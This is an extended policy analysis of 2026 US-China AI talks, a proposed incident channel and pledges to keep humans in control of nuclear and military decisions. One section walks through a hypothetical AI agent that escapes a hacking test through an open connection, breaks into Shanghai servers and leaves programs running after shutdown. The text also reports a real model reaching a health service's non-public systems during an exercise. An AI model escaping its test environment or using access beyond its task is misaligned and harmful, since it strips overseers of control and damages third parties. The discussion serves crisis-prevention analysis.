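The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other "non-state" actors (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

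Those talks began in New York on 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy, were there mainly for their eighth round of trade negotiations. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its closing sentence. But four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and named He and Bessent as its leads.

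American officials used the session to propose that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", a remark quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

### The American and Chinese texts

On the morning of 24 September, hours before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's remark beside Trump later that day that AI must always remain under human control. Within two days, both governments had nevertheless published an agreement to keep talking.

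The United States and China published the results separately, in different words. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026) says the two countries have "established" the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list of results, which Xinhua carried, says they "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Only the American wording would allow an October meeting. In both texts the countries promise a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and the Chinese text adds the memorandum on military crisis communication.

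The two governments also use different terms. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that surpass people, because the president dislikes the older name. Beijing seems to understand this. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' November meeting, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence, with no sign that they were discussing different things.

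China's separate account of the September talks also gives the two countries the task of jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI", as Lonergan notes, whereas the White House promised only to exchange views. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to keep the commitment that small. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

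### The November exchange

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wanted from the talks. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct line for reporting serious incidents, and that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about how far the two countries' interests differed. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would move the dialogue forward.

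Before a developer releases a model, testers may check whether it can write working cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people examining it. Two governments can compare how they run these tests without sharing the results. Comparing methods would also help with the incident channel, because officials who test for the same dangers are more likely to agree on what a serious incident is. Beijing had not publicly accepted this agenda, and its summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human judgment.

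The governments had announced no separate date for the exchange by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, with He Lifeng present. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks, and Trump listed super intelligence among the subjects for cooperation between the two countries. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The Chinese account doesn't mention a session of the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

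When Bessent described the trip's achievements on television the next day, the AI result he stressed was an understanding that people should be involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So as of 6 December, there is no public evidence that the Dialogue held a formal session in November. Bessent and He may have talked about AI in Shenzhen, and the two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the promised "exchange", which is a vague term. But no details have emerged about testing methods or how the channel will work. The two governments will have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

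### What the incident channel would need

Officials and scholars most often mention the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a model. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to open one each, and the two centres have exchanged arms-control notices ever since. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a secure line, staffed at all hours, that carries short messages in fixed formats. In 2013 the two governments extended the system to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election, so the format can at least carry a message about hacking.

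Al-Sayed also points out that giving notice is harder with AI than with missile tests. A government knows when it will test its own missile, but private companies build the frontier AI models, and American officials depend largely on those companies to tell them when something has gone wrong.

A working channel needs at least six things. The middle column below gives an example of each, and the last shows how little the two governments have made public.

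| Requirement | What a workable rule might be | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of an incident** | An AI system has acted outside its operator's control, or someone has stolen a dangerous model | Only that the channel is for AI incidents. Bessent has spoken of serious ones involving a country's own models |
| **Threshold for an alert** | The system has entered or disrupted a network in the other country, or could do so within hours | Nothing |
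| **Contact points** | A duty officer on each side at all hours, with authority to send a first message | Nothing |
| **Authentication** | A digital signature on every message, with keys that officials have exchanged in person | Nothing |
| **Protection of secrets** | A fixed form for times, network addresses and ways to stop the damage, with no questions about the model's design | Nothing |
| **Duty to reply** | Confirmation within 30 minutes and a first answer within six hours | Nothing, although Bessent expects alerts to be prompt |

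The definition of an AI incident will be the most political of these. Before the September talks, China's state television insisted on a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The distinction matters to Beijing in cases such as distillation, which American officials accuse Chinese companies of using to steal from American models. Those officials might call a large distillation campaign an AI incident, while Beijing would call it commercial competition.

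Bessent's idea that each country should report on its own models would also fit China's industry poorly. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi and run it anywhere, and the company cannot see what they do with it. If each government instead reported on operators in its territory, it would have to report only what it had some chance of finding out.

The threshold for sending an alert has to be high enough to keep alerts from becoming routine, but low enough that officials don't wait for certainty. Companies block hostile traffic all day, and AI systems will produce a growing share of it. If every attempt led to an alert, the duty officers would soon stop reading them. But an unnecessary alert takes a few people an hour or two, and failing to send a necessary one could do far more harm, so the rule should accept some false alarms. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's view, in the Bulletin of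 the Atomic Scientists, that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert.

Authentication matters more than it did in 1963 because AI can now imitate an official's voice or prose. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the recipient can check with a matching public key. It proves who sent the message but not that the message is true. To check its truth, the recipient needs details to compare with its own records, such as when the intrusion began and which addresses it came from.

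Those details need not reveal much about the model. A sender can identify a harmful file by its hash, a short number that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Administrators in the other country could then search their machines for a file with the same hash, so the sender would not have to supply the file itself. The sender would be most reluctant to disclose the software flaw that the AI system used to break in. The victim needs to know about the flaw to repair the damage, but the sender's own intelligence agencies may have been using it.

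### An escaped agent, hour by hour

In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In the following hypothetical case, an agent does more harm, to a victim in China, during a dispute over Taiwan.

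- Hour 0: An American laboratory is testing a new model's hacking ability on a sealed copy of a company network. The agent has to find a hidden file. Someone has left a connection to the internet open, and the agent goes through it to look elsewhere.
- Hour 2: The agent has broken into a cloud company in Shanghai and started thousands of search programs on its servers, which overload. A port stops loading ships, and two hospitals lose their appointment systems.
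- Hour 3: Engineers at the laboratory notice the traffic and shut the agent down. Its search programs keep running in Shanghai, and the engineers don't yet know where it has been.
- Hour 5: Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American addresses and find a technique they have never seen before. The Chinese navy uses the same port, so some officials suspect that the United States is preparing for war.
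- Hour 6: The laboratory tells the American government.
- Hour 7: An American duty officer sends an alert. An AI agent left a private company's test, and no government agency ordered the intrusion. The company stopped the agent at hour 3. The alert lists the addresses it used, the hashes of its search programs and the flaw it exploited.
- Hour 8: A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt. Technicians in Shanghai find the programs and delete them, and their logs show no new commands from America after hour 3.
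- Hour 10: The port reopens.

The alert shortened the disruption, though it did not prevent the first five hours, and it gave Beijing a reason not to retaliate. Without the alert, Chinese hackers might have shut down an American port that evening. American officials who had never heard of the escaped agent would then have taken the shutdown for an unprovoked attack in the middle of a crisis, and would have had to decide whether to retaliate themselves.

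Other accidents would move too quickly for the incident channel. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). An alert at hour 7 would be too late. The channel is best suited to accidents that spread through civilian networks over hours or days.

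Washington might also never send the alert. In the example, the laboratory waited three hours before telling the government, and a real company could wait much longer because its lawyers would worry about liability and its executives about the share price. Al-Sayed notes that some of the breaches since July became known only months later. Once officials knew, the intelligence agencies might object to disclosing the flaw. The White House might not want to admit to Beijing that an American company had lost control of its model, and might hope that nobody would trace the intrusion.

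If the alert did arrive, Beijing might not believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Checkable technical details would make the message more credible. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see an even chance that the attack was deliberate. They think an innocent American government would send such details within a few hours 60% of the time, and a guilty one only 5% of the time, because the details would reveal a useful flaw. If the details arrive, the probability of a deliberate attack falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%. If they don't, it rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

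A channel therefore changes what Beijing can infer from Washington's silence. Without a channel, an innocent government is almost as likely to stay silent as a guilty one, so Beijing can learn little from silence. Once Washington has promised to send alerts, the lack of one looks like evidence of guilt, even if the real reason is that a company didn't tell the government about the incident. This misreading becomes more dangerous the more seriously Beijing takes the channel.

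Al-Sayed concludes that an incident channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That is too strong, because companies have disclosed several incidents voluntarily, and an alert based on such a disclosure could still calm a crisis. But a law requiring laboratories to report an escape within an hour or two would probably improve the channel more than better equipment would. Al-Sayed also worries that notices between governments could draw attention away from developers' responsibility for their own failures.

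### What to discuss first

The most detailed proposal for the Dialogue's agenda came before the New York session, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party. The paper urged the two governments to start with loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. It called for an "AI red phone", a narrow shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on ways to slow the development of the most powerful models, a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a joint statement from the two presidents. So far the governments have agreed to only the phone, and they have not yet announced that it works.

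Others would have started with different measures. American and Chinese security experts proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for autonomous AI incidents (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that countries should first agree on something every government could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's promises, and finally create a global alert system. Trump and Xi have begun with the alerts. This order is reasonable for two governments that distrust each other, because an alert system can do some good before anyone has worked out how to verify promises.

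The argument for beginning with loss of control is that neither government wants it. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory is likely to damage American networks too. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to fear this, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The party probably considers American laboratories the most likely source of such a system, because competitors and investors put so much pressure on them. If so, Beijing has a selfish interest in hearing how those laboratories prevent accidents. The think tank suggested that American officials open with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and then take Chinese questions.

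Loss of control is also a better starting point than limits on weapons, because neither side has to give up a military advantage. The first serious objection to discussing it is that the talks could leak valuable information. An honest account of how a model escaped reveals what the model can do and what flaws it can find. The Center for American Progress argues that better methods of controlling AI are not a lasting competitive advantage and should be public. That is only partly true, because a method that makes a model obey its operators also makes it more useful, to an army as much as to a company. For example, researchers developed training on people's ratings of a model's answers partly as a safety method, and it then helped turn raw language models into successful products such as ChatGPT.

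The two countries should be selective about what they share. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks they could start with limited, nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, though he warns that distrust could slow even that. A good first subject would be how to seal off a test network. A Chinese laboratory that learned to do this better would be less likely to cause an accident in America and would gain little competitive advantage.

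Another objection is that Beijing could use the talks to buy time while its companies catch up. Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of Washington, and claim that the Trump administration asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Talks can buy time only if one side holds back because of them, and the AI Dialogue does not require either side to. Lonergan points out that it would not restrain either country's progress or change the balance between them. The Commerce Department tightened access to AI chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

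The objection would be much stronger against an agreement to slow down, because a country that kept such an agreement while its rival cheated could lose its lead. On 8 September, Bessent gave this reason for rejecting a pause, saying that "the Chinese won't pause". It would therefore be better to delay the proposed working group until the two governments have some experience of exchanging alerts. Otherwise, American officials would have to defend the whole Dialogue against the charge that it was a pause in disguise.

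The complaint that the talks produce only words is harder to answer. The governments have published no rules for the channel and appear to have let November pass without a formal session. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency comes. They are right that officials who don't know each other work together poorly in a crisis, but the military channels show that the habit can lapse just when it is needed. An incident channel does have one advantage over a general promise, because the two governments can test it. They could run a drill with an invented accident and time the reply. If they have not done even that by the middle of 2027, the complaint will have proved correct.

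### Talks led by economic officials

The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier for the economy lead the talks on runaway AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes this choice to the fairly frequent and stable channel that the trade teams had already built over several rounds of negotiations. According to the same analysis, the AI talks were therefore likely to lean towards trade, and export controls in particular.

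Attaching the dialogue to trade talks makes it harder to abandon on impulse. Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contact as a protest, with little harm to itself, but it could lose tariff cuts and access to American goods if it suspended trade talks. Bessent and He are also far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and Bessent can take a problem straight to the president.

But economic negotiators are used to trading concessions, and they might treat safety the same way. Beijing could ask for chips in return for agreeing on a definition of an incident, or Washington could hold back technical briefings until China bought more soybeans. If the tariff truce collapsed, the AI Dialogue might too. The Treasury does not test frontier models or run an emergency desk for computer networks. Bessent is a political appointee, so a dialogue that depended on him could end with a change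 of government, as the Geneva talks did.

The governments could avoid most of this by separating the channel from the talks. Bessent and He would agree on the rules and review each incident afterwards. Career officials, perhaps at the American cybersecurity agency CISA and at CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, would send the alerts and would have orders to keep sending them whatever happened to tariffs. They could also exchange a test message every day, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did every hour, to find any fault before they needed the line.

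## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have also tried to rule out some dangerous acts. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this narrow statement in almost the same words. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in major military actions. This understanding would cover far more than the Lima statement, but Bessent appears to be the only source for it, and he described it in more than one way.

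### The Lima statement of 2024

After Biden and Xi met in Lima in 2024, each government published its own summary, and they signed nothing. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed" the need "to maintain human control over the decision to ...". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the rest of the clause is identical.

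The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The first Chinese summary left this out, but a fuller account from the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), included it less than four hours later and changed "stressed" to "affirmed". The first summary probably left it out to be brief, not because of a disagreement.

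The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, though it appears in a paragraph about AI. Reuters reporters Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, took it to mean that people, not AI, should make the decision. That is the natural reading, but a person can control a decision even after software has done most of the analysis. The word "maintain" implies that people already had control, so neither country had to change anything. The phrase "the decision to use" also leaves out everything that happens before and after it.

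In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan defended the statement's modest wording. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. But he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought they had to start with basic principles. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) noted that China had never made such a statement before.

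The two governments had no obvious forum for developing the agreement further. China had broken off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks that July, citing arms sales to Taiwan, as Arms Control Today reported. Biden had only two months left in office, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that Trump would keep the agreement. Beijing, at least, has not dropped the pledge, which China's state broadcaster repeated in October 2026 in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

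### The Shenzhen understanding of 2026

Bessent described the newer understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. He then said that AI must not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

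These are different promises. "Any military decisions" would include the automatic guns that American and Chinese warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying just above the waves may leave a crew only seconds to react, so neither navy is likely to give up the automatic setting. The leaders therefore probably meant "major" decisions, if they agreed on a wording at all, but nobody has defined "major." The first version also presupposes that AI will make military decisions and requires only that people take part.

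The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported only a proposal by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The proposal covers all AI, and the account never mentions military decisions. The White House does not appear to have published its own text of the understanding, and there seems to be no joint text. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

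Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things that their staff never write down, and Trump had a reason to avoid a formal text, since he spoke against global AI rules the same day (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But Washington has previously claimed agreements with Xi that Beijing did not confirm. After the May summit, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. Arms Control Today found neither point in the Chinese statements.

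### Where AI could enter the nuclear chain

A president or general secretary decides whether to use nuclear weapons near the end of a long process, and AI could help at every stage of it. Satellites and radars look for missile launches, and analysts judge whether an alarm is real and what the enemy intends. Planners prepare options. After the leader chooses one, communications networks send the order to submarine, bomber and missile crews, who carry it out.

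| Stage | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement apply? | Does the Shenzhen understanding apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Judge whether a flash seen from space is a missile launch | No | Probably not |
| **Analysis** | Combine intelligence reports and estimate the enemy's intentions | No | Probably not |
| **Planning** | Choose targets and draft the leader's options | No | Unclear |
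| **Decision** | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, but a person need only be "involved" |
| **Communication** | Find a working route for the order when an attack has cut the usual ones | No | Unclear |
| **Launch** | Fire when the order arrives, or when leaders no longer answer | Arguable | Arguable |

The most serious gap in the Lima pledge is that it doesn't cover the warnings that lead to a decision to use nuclear weapons. A missile fired from China would take about half an hour to reach the American mainland, and the president would have only part of that time to decide. If an AI system gave a false warning of an attack with 98% confidence and the president ordered retaliation, the United States would start a nuclear war without breaking the pledge, because a human controlled the decision.

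China used to be less exposed to this danger, because it kept most of its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. The Pentagon says in its annual reports on the Chinese military that Beijing is now preparing to launch as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. If so, Chinese leaders will depend much more on the accuracy of those sensors and of any software that interprets their data.

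The last stage is doubtful because a leader can make a decision long before it takes effect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which officers could switch on during a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the high command, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. A modern government could replace those officers with software. It might say that its leader had controlled the decision by switching the system on, and the Lima sentence does not clearly contradict that.

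The American military openly plans to use AI in the stages before a nuclear decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders handle information faster but must never make nuclear decisions for them. This position is consistent with the Lima statement but does not address the false-alarm problem.

### What "involved" could mean

The difficulty is greater in conventional war, which moves faster and involves far more decisions. Suppose a war has begun near Taiwan and American drones are attacking radars on the Chinese coast. A human being is involved in each of these arrangements:

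- An officer studies the evidence on each radar and has ten minutes to approve or refuse the strike.
- An officer receives a list of 40 radars and approves all of them in two minutes, or three seconds each.
- The drones choose their own targets, and a supervisor can cancel any attack within 15 seconds.
- At six in the morning, a commander approves a plan that lets drones strike any radar that switches on in a certain area before nightfall. At two in the afternoon, a drone attacks one that the commander never knew about.

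All four would satisfy Bessent's wording, though most people would probably imagine the first. The fourth resembles naval mining. Navies have laid mines for well over a century without knowing which ships would hit them, but a person still decided to lay them. If the two presidents agreed to a ceasefire at noon, however, the attack at two would break it unless someone could recall the drones in time.

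The word "control" in the Lima statement is stronger than "involved", because a person who controls a decision must at least be able to change it. A useful pledge on conventional weapons would also use "control" and would specify how far in advance a person may approve an attack.

Small clashes that could start a war by accident are another gap. If an American uncrewed boat shot down a Chinese drone, neither side would have launched a "major military operation", so the Shenzhen understanding would apply only in Bessent's broadest version, the version both navies have the most reason to reject.

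### Whether human supervisors use their judgement

A person with the time and authority to overrule a machine may still not do it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that pointed out problems. When the computer missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it. A reviewer who behaved that way would stop only about a third of a machine's wrong recommendations.

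In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, to identify whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some participants then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, which the experimenters described as either more or less thoroughly tested, and could change their answer. This allowed them to measure how often advice changed people's minds and whether its source mattered.

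People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People also relied more on advice when the task was harder or when they believed the adviser was highly competent. These findings are a concern for armed forces, which now give AI tools to large numbers of people after a short course. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake, and the survey of West Point cadets found some evidence that officers in training judge such advice better.

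Real operators have made the same error. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom an AI system had marked as a militant, though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts checked every target independently.

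People also make mistakes that a machine would not. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was diving towards them. Human control therefore does not always lead to a better decision. The best argument for keeping it over nuclear weapons comes from September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. He doubted the warning partly because the system was new and he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A later officer whose AI system had been right for ten years might find it much harder to doubt.

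In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a mistake of this kind nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. The US military began planning a response after an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst had used AI to help prepare the report and misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, 2026). CCTV News, citing one of the CNN reporters, says an officer took a second look at the intelligence and only then learned that a chatbot had been used to help produce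 it.

A human check worked in the end, but only after earlier ones had failed. The analyst, the people who passed the report on and the commanders who prepared to act on it were all human, so every step of the near miss would have complied with the Shenzhen understanding. A rule requiring intelligence reports to state where AI contributed would have been more useful, because the officer could have asked the right question sooner.

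### American and Chinese national rules

The best-known American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. A person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own, before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Presumably a commander could satisfy the directive by approving a morning plan for drones, provided that the weapons had passed their tests.

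American nuclear policy has been stricter. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. This covers much of the warning, analysis, communication and launch that the Lima sentence omits. In December 2024 Congress also made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

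China says that weapons must remain under human control, and in 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition of such weapons is extremely narrow, covering only those that are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a ban on these terms would barely constrain China. In a 2022 working paper, China called other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can suspend them at any time.

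Each country can point to the other's ambitions for military AI. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum that calls for an "AI-first" American force. CCTV News criticised the memorandum and compared the risks of military AI with those of nuclear weapons. It did not dwell on China's own plans, but the Chinese armed forces have spent years preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would speed up every part of a battle.

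### International declarations

Neither the United States nor China has steadily supported international rules on military AI. The main series of meetings on the subject is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None of the texts from these meetings is legally binding.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **REAIM call to action**, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
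| **Political Declaration on military AI**, led by Washington, November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **REAIM blueprint**, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **REAIM declaration**, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China refused the Seoul blueprint, which contained the broad nuclear language about informing and executing decisions, but accepted the narrower Lima sentence about ten weeks later. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan said only that there had been no such agreement a year earlier at Woodside. Chinese officials may have objected to the blueprint's broader wording, which could limit their plans for early warning, or they may have preferred a text negotiated with Washington alone to one that American allies had helped write.

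The United States has had trouble with that language too. An early draft of its Political Declaration included a similar nuclear clause, but the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023 omitted it.

At A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead. The United States had also moved away from such agreements at the United Nations. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, when China abstained, but voted against a follow-up in late 2025.

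The Shenzhen understanding came nine months after both governments declined a longer, more specific text. This makes it harder to believe that either government intended to accept a serious limit.

### Whether the pledges are worth having

Critics can fairly say that neither government gave anything up in the Lima statement. Neither wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and Sullivan admitted that there was no imminent danger of it. A promise to continue an existing practice reveals little about a government's intentions. The promise is also hard to check. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program gives the final approval, and a government could change the software the day after inspectors left.

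The nuclear pledge needs little verification because each country would keep it out of self-interest. A leader who gave launch authority to software would lose personal control over the most important decision a government can make, and in most circumstances would gain little. Xi, who has concentrated power in his own hands, is particularly unlikely to want that.

The exception is a government that fears an attack on its leaders and wants retaliation to be automatic. The Lima statement could help in that case, because officials who oppose such a system can cite their own leader's position. A Chinese engineer who proposed a fully automatic version of Perimeter would have to explain why it did not contradict Xi's public position. American planners and lawyers can use the statement in the same way. There is no public evidence that the statement has changed a particular programme, and there may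 never be, because nuclear planning is so secret.

A one-sentence pledge can also give later talks a starting point. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration did not itself eliminate any missiles, but it helped both leaders justify negotiations, and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of them. The five main nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began making nuclear threats. The 1985 declaration led to a treaty because, unlike in 2022, the leaders wanted to go further.

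The case for the Shenzhen understanding is weaker because each side has an interest in breaking it. In conventional war, the side that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to the side that doesn't. Each military would therefore be tempted to loosen its rules and would suspect the other of having already done so. A pledge under such pressure needs exact terms, and this one has no published terms. It could even do harm if leaders believed it had removed a danger that it barely reduces.

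Trump and Xi could improve on both pledges when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The easiest step would be to publish the Shenzhen understanding as a single sentence, with matching English and Chinese texts. A better step would be to extend the Lima statement to attack warning, by promising that neither country will treat an AI system's judgement as sufficient proof of a nuclear attack. The United States would give up very little, because it already looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar. China might hesitate because its early-warning network is newer and less complete, but it would have at least as much to lose from a false alarm.

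## Safety steps each country takes alone, and unofficial talks

Crisis channels and pledges need both governments, but either one can make its own AI systems safer alone. Parallel measures are safety steps that each country takes for its own reasons, without a joint agreement. For example, the US government has reason to want American test networks sealed whatever China does, because an escaped agent could shut down a hospital in Ohio as easily as a port in China.

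### The argument for AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) builds a policy on this kind of self-interest. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. Even the best scientists don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. He therefore cares more about both countries getting better at building AI safely than about their adopting the same rules.

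Sheehan still wants the two countries to talk. Each could share warnings about new threats and ways of testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading human control. Officials would also learn what the other country was doing about safety. Without that knowledge, they will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other. A Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" has proved nothing, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has really thought about it.

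Some methods of testing for a dangerous ability also show how to build it. Sheehan would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would argue over rough guesses. Sheehan also rejects trading safety measures for chips, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

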